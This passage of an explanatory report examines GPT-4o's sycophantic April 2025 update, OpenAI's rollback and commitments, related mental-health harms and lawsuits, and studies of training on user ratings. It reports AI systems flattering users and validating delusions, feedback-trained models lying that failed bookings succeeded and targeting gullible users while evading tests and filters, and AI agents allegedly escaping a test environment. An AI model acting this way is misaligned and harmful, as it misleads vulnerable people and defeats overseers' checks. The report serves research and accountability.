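A patch can also look more complete than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old weights led the model to praise 10% of ordinary weak plans and 15% of those whose owners had written about dreaming of the café for years, and that the new weights raised these figures to 32% and 70%. If the new instruction cuts the odds of praise to a quarter in both groups, the figures fall to about 11% and 37%. A tester who used only ordinary plans would think the instruction had almost undone the update, although the emotionally invested owners would still get undue praise more than twice as often as before the update.

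Restoring the old weights returns both groups to their earlier figures. It also works before the cause is known, which mattered in April because OpenAI had combined several changes and was still investigating. OpenAI said the rollback took about a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. But the rollback also removed what Altman had described as "some very good parts" of the update.

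A rollback also brings back any faults in the version it restores, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the March version had problems of its own. A company can usually find a better version one step back after a sudden fault, but after a slow drift it may have to go back many versions, and give up many improvements, to reach one without the fault.

Neither remedy could change what people had already read. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had notified users who had received responses it later linked to safety concerns. OpenAI published two blog posts and a release note, but someone who had taken the model's advice about their medication would have had to come across one of them and realize that it applied to their own conversation.

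### The criticism and OpenAI's commitments

Some critics thought the problem went beyond one update. Shear warned that models tuned to please people become "suck-ups" that can't disagree even when the user needs them to, and said the same pressure applied to other companies' models, including Microsoft's Copilot. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that targeted fixes might help a little, but fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

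VentureBeat quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it, and that AI would soon be capable of a more skillful kind. His explanation of the outcry is plausible, since the crudest replies spread the most. But the public examples include only flattery that somebody noticed, which makes it harder to support his belief that models could not yet flatter more skillfully.

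OpenAI's April 29 post did little to satisfy critics. Willison called it "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that the company had published anything about the problem on its news site. OpenAI promised to adjust its training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy, let more users test models before release, and expand its evaluations. It also said that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people, and that users would be able to choose among several. Choice is a good answer to complaints about emoji or a gushing tone, but it does less for a café owner who picks the most supportive personality and still needs to hear about a problem with the rent. Jang made a similar distinction on Reddit when she said that future models would have to tell affirming support from uncritical agreement.

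OpenAI made firmer commitments in its May 2 post, the most important of which concerned the launch decision it had got wrong in April. It would formally approve a model's behavior before each launch, and problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release. It also committed to acting on imperfect measurements or testers' judgments even when A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about the April update could have stopped its release.

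OpenAI also said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations;
- treat people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as a more meaningful part of its safety work.

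On the last item, OpenAI admitted that this use had been much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus.

Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had no test for sycophancy, and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. Ryan Lowe, who had also worked at OpenAI, was glad to see more information but considered any use of thumbs-up data in training risky. OpenAI had not promised to stop using that data, and its May 2 post still described it as often useful.

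The effect of the new launch rule depended on how OpenAI applied it. The post didn't say who would make the final decision or how strongly testers would have to object to stop a launch. It also tied approval to each launch and didn't commit OpenAI to comparing a new model with versions from several updates earlier, so a series of small increases in flattery could still pass.

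## The March version that stayed in use

OpenAI made these commitments while ChatGPT was running on the March version of GPT-4o. In its May 2 post, OpenAI said that version gave "more balanced responses", which was probably fair compared with the update it had just withdrawn. But the March version, known inside the company as GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It remained the default for more than three months. Much of the harm since linked to GPT-4o developed over months, and some of it began before OpenAI released the April 25 update.

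### Which version came back

Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. The newsletter *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names one from November 2024, but OpenAI's release notes point to March 2025. They list GPT-4o updates on January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025, and in the April 29 entry, OpenAI wrote that it had reverted "the most recent update". That leaves the March version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also name. The newsletter's error may come from how OpenAI labels models for developers. OpenAI had given them the March version under a rolling name, chatgpt-4o-latest, and promised a dated one within weeks, so the November label may have been the newest for GPT-4o that included a date.

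In its March release note, OpenAI called the model "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". The model wrote cleaner code and used fewer emojis, and early testers thought it better understood what they implied. Nothing in the note suggested that it praised people more, and the drop in emojis might have led readers to expect less gushing.

The evidence that the March version did flatter people is testimony. Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates, which would include March's if he meant the phrase literally. Fortune also blamed a series of updates, and eWeek wrote that the problem seemed to stem from the March 27 update. Both reports may be based on Altman's post and the same users' complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on interviews with employees, which makes their account stronger, but they give no measurements.

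After the rollback, Anna Stewart of CNN asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It answered that no evidence supports any human being a literal deity. A few days earlier, Fortune had described a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The later reply looks better, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Stewart asked a question with an obvious answer and the other user described a feeling. One sensible reply to an easy question is also little evidence of how the restored model would have treated a weak café plan.

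In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly asked the April update about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea "has potential". OpenAI could have put that question and a few hundred like it to the November, January, March and April versions and graded the answers, but its posts about the rollback contain no such scores.

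Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI went back only as far as the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This was defensible in an emergency, since the March version had already run for four weeks without a comparable outcry and people had come to rely on its better code. But milder flattery may never cause an outcry, so those four weeks were weak evidence that the version was sound. OpenAI also needed a better justification for keeping it for three months than for using it as a stopgap for a week.

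Between the rollback and the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's release notes list one change to GPT-4o, a May 12 adjustment to its image-generation instructions. The company had just promised to announce even subtle updates, so the March version probably changed little, although OpenAI may have edited the system prompt without saying so.

| Period | Version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Time in use |
|---|---|---|
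| January 29 – March 27, 2025 | January version | 8 weeks |
| March 27 – April 24, 2025 | March version | 4 weeks |
| April 24 – April 29, 2025 | April 25 update, counting its rollout and withdrawal | 5 days |
| April 29 – early August 2025 | March version again | about 14 weeks |
| August 2025 – February 13, 2026 | Probably the March version, as an option for paying users | about 6 months |

These dates limit the share of harm that the withdrawn update is likely to have caused. From March 27 until early August, the March version was the default for about 128 days and the April update for about five. If both did the same harm per day to the same number of users, the April update would account for about 4% of the total. If it was five times as harmful per day, its share would be about 16%. This is a rough estimate, because a delusion that took hold in those five days could have kept growing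 for months under the restored version. But the fact that the April update is the best-known version is not enough reason to attribute a harm to it.

### Early warnings that looked like praise

In March 2025, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a surge of puzzling emails. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had, and they believed it was revealing deep truths about the universe to them. Altman passed the emails to some of his senior staff to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had alerted OpenAI to the new behavior.

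Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say when in March the emails arrived. If most came before the 27th, the senders were using the January version, and the problem is at least one update older than the version OpenAI restored. The problem could also have come from something other than the model's weights, such as the memory feature OpenAI was improving. The reporters attribute the change in ChatGPT to a series of updates in early 2025 that also increased usage, which fits either explanation.

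The emails came from people who were delighted with the product. In late April users posted screenshots because the replies annoyed or alarmed them, but somebody who believes ChatGPT has revealed the secrets of the universe has no reason to complain. They will probably click thumbs-up and come back the next day, so their conversation would count as a success on every measure in the A/B test.

OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company couldn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

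OpenAI did have some reason to look. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how an early language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. People were then using the company's technology through Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and some had come to depend on it. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

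OpenAI first studied its own users' emotional attachment in the fall of 2024, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. The finding was still a warning for OpenAI, which judged updates partly by how often people came back, because a higher return rate could mean more of the heavy use associated with these outcomes.

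Looking back over 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

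These cases are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes encouraged delusions, but much weaker evidence of how often it caused a crisis. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, and many of them would have become ill in those months anyway, some while they were using it. But most people who have such a crisis never speak to a reporter, so the true number is surely higher than 50. The reporters also don't sort the cases by model version.

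### What the 0.07% estimate measures

OpenAI began to estimate the scale of the problem after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. A team under Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, analyzed a sample of conversations. OpenAI published the results in October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also reports how clinicians compared replies from GPT-4o and the October update of GPT-5.

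| What the conversation showed | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Reduction in undesired replies, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them together counts some people two or three times. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a figure of about three million people a week, which matches the sum of the three rows.

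The 0.07% figure could be too high or too low, because the signs are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI says it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 users in every million actually show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 180 people correctly and about 500 wrongly. That comes to 0.07% of users, although the true rate is 0.02%. A detector with no false alarms that missed half the real cases would also give 0.07% if the true rate were 0.14%.

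Even a perfect count would not measure harm done by GPT-4o. A user who was already manic when they opened ChatGPT and got a sensible answer would still be counted in the 0.07%. Most users were also on GPT-5 by then. To learn what GPT-4o had contributed, OpenAI would have needed the same estimate from the spring, when it wasn't yet looking for distress.

The clinicians' comparison is better evidence about GPT-4o itself. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the newer model. So a chatbot could do better in such conversations than GPT-4o did. Sycophancy may not have been the reason, since a reply can also fail by leaving out a crisis line. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, doesn't say which version of GPT-4o it used, and reports that pairs of experts agreed on 71% to 77% of replies.

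Problems remained after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 mental health conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them. Its automated grader rated 27% of replies from the August version fully acceptable, and 92% of those from the October update. Long conversations are harder still. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford whose lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, praised the newer model's advice but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI later called recognizing risk that emerges over time a "difficult, long-term challenge", because the signs can be subtle and spread across messages that look ordinary.

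### Users bring GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users found it cold and protested. Within days, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers and to watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," he wrote on Reddit, as quoted in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

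OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because of public complaints, and in August it brought GPT-4o back just as fast for the same reason. But a company that relies on users to report sycophancy will keep a sycophantic model if the people who write in are the ones who like it.

OpenAI had reasons for restoring GPT-4o that were unrelated to flattery. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Removing the model could also do harm. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as if they had lost a friend, and that isolated people might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. By October, OpenAI was also redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models, so a GPT-4o user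 in visible distress might get an answer from a different model.

Users can become attached to a chatbot that is kind and also mentions the missing rent, so attachment isn't proof of sycophancy. One person on X compared GPT‑4o with other models that can say "I love you" and wrote, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it." We can't tell from this whether they had been getting warmth or undue agreement. Users may not know either, because someone who has received both in the same replies for months has had little chance to learn which they would miss.

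OpenAI kept moving towards the warmer style. In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". The same month, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote to staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

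The memo shows that the commercial pressure behind the April decision was still there six months later. It doesn't show that OpenAI decided to make its models more sycophantic, and there are harmless ways to attract 5% more users. But staff who had a warmer candidate model with better return rates would again have had a strong reason to release it. If OpenAI had kept its May promise, this time they would also have had sycophancy tests to consult.

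On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, with "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day". Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of users a day. The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people liked the model, because free users couldn't select it.

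Users protested again. A host of the TBPN podcast told Altman during a live recording that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in, and some people tried to build copies by training other models on its output. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, six months after releasing a model it considered safer. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists an exception for business and education customers, who could use GPT-4o inside their customized chatbots until April 3. Developers could still use it through the API.

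### What the lawsuits allege

By November 2026, OpenAI was facing lawsuits from families, users and states, not all of them about sycophancy. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's November 16 suit alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported on them.

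The suits that eight other states filed on October 14 come closer. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly charge that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so these are not eight independent findings. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

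Private plaintiffs had made similar claims earlier. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of their cases, so one judge handles them together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' motion, which covered the first eight. Five of those involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that coordinating the cases does not address their merits.

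The best-known plaintiffs are the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. He signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking with it about suicide in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. These conversations began weeks before the April 25 update, so the update can't have started them.

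OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The same transcript could contain many correct referrals and some terrible replies.

Another pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on April 13, 2026, a federal judge allowed his estate's suit to go ahead alongside a separate one on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge decided only that the cases were different enough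 to run in parallel and did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The request serves the company's interests, but the claim about filings is true, since a complaint presents one side's selection from what may be thousands of messages.

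The courts must also decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because product liability law covers products and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". The nearest precedent, a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, may not help much. National Law Review reads it as holding that a chatbot can count as a product, while Mondaq writes that the court left the question open and that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

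The lawsuits could still produce better evidence about the March version than anyone has published, if they reveal dated transcripts and records of which model wrote each reply. OpenAI could then take a conversation up to a crucial message, have each version of GPT-4o answer that message a hundred times, and count the harmful replies. If, hypothetically, the January version encouraged a delusion in 5 replies and the March version in 30, the March update had made such replies much more likely. The earlier replies in the conversation would complicate the test because they carry the tone of whichever version wrote them. Even a clear result wouldn't show what the person would have done after a better answer.

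## Studies of what training on user feedback does

OpenAI published no test that isolates the effect of its new ratings signal, and outside researchers can't run one because they don't have GPT-4o's training recipe or ChatGPT's ratings. They have instead used simulated users, other companies' chatbots and public datasets of human preferences. Their results make OpenAI's explanation plausible but incomplete, and also point to a kind of harm that would be much harder to spot than the flattery of April 2025.

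### Training on simulated ratings

Some months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. This was an early experiment and involved no real people. It covered four kinds of conversation:

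- Therapy: a user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling, and wants encouragement.
- Booking: the chatbot tries to buy a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- Advice: a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking.
- Politics: a user asks a question that gives away their opinion.

The simulated user scored each reply from 1 to 10. From every 160 conversations, the researchers treated the ten highest-scoring as thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest-scoring as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on these with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses labeled good or bad instead of the side-by-side comparisons used in ordinary RLHF. The new model then talked with more simulated users, and the cycle repeated until the scores stopped rising. A company could do much the same by releasing a model,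 collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and retraining.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had safety training and rarely encouraged harmful behavior at the start, but within a few rounds of training it did so often. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and wrote, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." In the booking conversations, the model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behavior increase in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

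The researchers acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and users in the advice conversations had a good experience if they took the harmful step. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often training on real ratings would produce such behavior. It does show that optimizing for ratings can overcome a model's earlier safety training. But in the basic version ratings were the only reward, whereas OpenAI combined them with other signals.

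### Harm that reaches only some users

A person who asks a chatbot for help with gambling usually wants to stop and may well prefer a reply that helps them do it, so in a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The profiles of the susceptible 2% suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. After training, the model encouraged the susceptible users' harmful urges and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

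This follows from the formula in the earlier café examples, because training reweights the responses to each prompt separately and the profile is part of the prompt. In a hypothetical example, 2% of café owners have a note in their profile that they rely on the chatbot's approval. These owners give a thumbs-up to 80% of undeserved praise and 40% of corrections. All other owners give one to 40% of undeserved praise and 60% of corrections. The model starts by praising 30% of weak plans in both groups, and β is 10.

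Training then cuts undeserved praise to about 5% for most owners and raises it to about 96% for the other 2%. Across all owners, the rate falls from 30% to 7%. A developer who tested the model on a random sample of owners would conclude that training on ratings had nearly eliminated its sycophancy.

The model can learn to target susceptible users without a profile that calls them gullible. In one version of the experiment, the profiles of susceptible users mentioned red objects and those of other users mentioned blue ones, and the model learned to use the color. In another, Williams and colleagues removed the profiles and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the model could tell users apart only by their replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these versions were susceptible, which made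 the pattern easier to learn than it would be with 2%. Still, deleting sensitive labels from a chatbot's memory would probably not prevent this kind of targeting.

Paid raters give a model less to exploit than users do. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a reply, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

The April update had almost the opposite problem, because it flattered people who found the flattery ridiculous and complained. OpenAI has not reported that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users. If GPT-4o had done so, those users would have been the least likely to object, like the people who wrote to Altman in March because they were delighted with ChatGPT.

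### Safeguards and tests that missed the problem

The first of two kinds of safeguard that Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. The therapy model remained harmful even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the safeguard could have made a developer more confident in a model that was still encouraging people to gamble.

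The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had missed many of these subtler replies, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them counted as deception. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the blatant examples, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

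The public sycophancy tests came from Sharma and colleagues (2023). In one, a user suggests an answer to a quiz question. In another, a user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution and says whether they like it. Training on ratings often left scores unchanged, even when every simulated user was susceptible. When only 2% were, the researchers could not distinguish the trained therapy model from the original by its scores. The tests didn't trigger the behavior because none of them included a gullible gambler asking for permission.

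Checking the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on worked better, at least for blatant harm. Only the developer can easily do this, because outsiders don't have the training conversations. Asking the model to write out its reasoning helped less. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a reviewer could have mistaken the reasoning for genuine concern. Other researchers have found that written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's answer.

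### Ratings from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about real users. The researchers used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude without exposing users' messages. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Of these three risks, severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

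The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated. Those flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. In some of the flagged conversations in the main sample, Claude had endorsed stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it had written personal messages that users sent and later regretted, and one of these users wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

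This fits the concern that harmful replies can get good ratings, but it doesn't prove that people rated them well because of the harmful part. Someone who asks for help writing a difficult message to a partner may click thumbs-up because the message is well written. The tool mostly measured potential harm, since transcripts rarely show what the person did next. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. But if the pattern is real, average ratings would be a poor way to detect it, because the most serious conversations are so rare.

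Training on user ratings doesn't always change a model's behavior in the same way. The two versions that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions said goodbye more often than the baseline version and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Staff at OpenAI, by contrast, complained that HH was too eager to keep people talking. A developer therefore can't predict what ratings will encourage just from knowing that people like pleasant replies, because it also depends on when people click and what they have just read.

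### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined whether people preferred replies that agreed with the user in HH-RLHF, a public collection of Anthropic's training data in which crowdworkers chose between pairs of replies. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs using 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply crowdworkers chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

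The team also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with it above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so the bare corrections were compared with unusually strong replies. People who chose between the agreeing replies and the explained corrections also tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. The café owner may likewise respond better to a worked-out budget than to a single line about missing rent.

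In an October 2026 study of three collections, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded the validity of users' claims to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public write a prompt and vote for one of two models' answers. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

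For each pair, the researchers compared how agreeable the two replies were on their seven-step scale. The gap in the table is the share of pairs where people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share where they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
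| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall gaps are small, and some of the preference is for agreeing with users when they are right. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

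The last column is more worrying. It covers moral judgments and accounts of other people's behavior that the grader considered invalid, so the reply should have challenged them. Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

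Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that some of the difference could come from how each project collected judgments. A Chatbot Arena voter judges answers to their own question and may pick whichever they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. The collections also contain different mixes of prompts, and the researchers didn't run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

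ChatGPT's ratings probably resemble Chatbot Arena's votes more than the others, because the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, as Schulman does, that such judgments make models more sycophantic. They suggest that people who hold a misconception may mark down a reply that corrects it. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, so it isn't a clear example of independent judging. An important difference between Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT is that Chatbot Arena voters see two answers, so they can notice when one raises a problem the other ignores. A ChatGPT user who reads only that the café plan is brilliant may not realize that the reply left out a problem.

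### How a weak preference can have a large effect

A reward model learns little about agreement from pairs in which both replies agree with the user equally. Without those pairs, the Meta figures show that people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages correspond to score differences of about 0.35 and 0.10.

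The next table applies those differences to a model that starts by praising 30% of weak café plans. It assumes that the reward model learns a general preference for agreement and that no other signal opposes it. The scores aren't thumbs-up rates, so the values of β can't be compared with those in the earlier café examples.

| Optimization strength | Weak plans praised, score difference 0.35 | Weak plans praised, score difference 0.10 |
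|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 38% | 32% |
| β = 5 | 71% | 41% |
| β = 10 | 93% | 54% |

Raters who choose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time can therefore produce a model that praises nearly every weak plan. A real reward model also learns that people like accurate answers, which would counteract this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three collections, so they can't say which effect would be stronger. But they warn that even a collection full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. The model might then praise a weak plan because raters had approved of agreement with correct statements.

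Averages can also hide prompts on which the reward favors the wrong answer. To look for these, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored every reply with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, an overall average could have hidden this problem.

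The team next had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. This may help explain a mixed result from 2023. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on work that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes more often.

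The claim that users reward flattery is too broad. It fits Chatbot Arena's votes on invalid moral claims, and it may fit the rated Claude conversations, but it doesn't fit Community Alignment. OpenAI's explanation can be right even if most users dislike flattery. It requires only that flattering replies earned more reward on enough prompts, and that the other signals no longer offset this. ChatGPT's ratings would show how often users rewarded undeserved praise, but none of these collections includes them.

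### Other causes of sycophancy

Users who don't want flattery could also make a model more sycophantic if their ratings reward warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether a warmer style affects accuracy. They took 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations and rewrote the replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o, on the new replies, without using ratings or reinforcement learning.

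The warm models' error rate on tests of factual and medical knowledge was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. A developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

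Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on colder replies to the same messages. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warm style caused the errors, not fine-tuning in general. Rewriting the replies to be warmer may still have softened some corrections. The paper's 2026 *Nature* version has a more cautious title, in which training for warmth "can" reduce accuracy. A friendly reply can still point out a mistake, so warmth need not reduce accuracy. But if ChatGPT users clicked thumbs-up because they liked a warm tone, training on those clicks could have made the model less likely to correct them.

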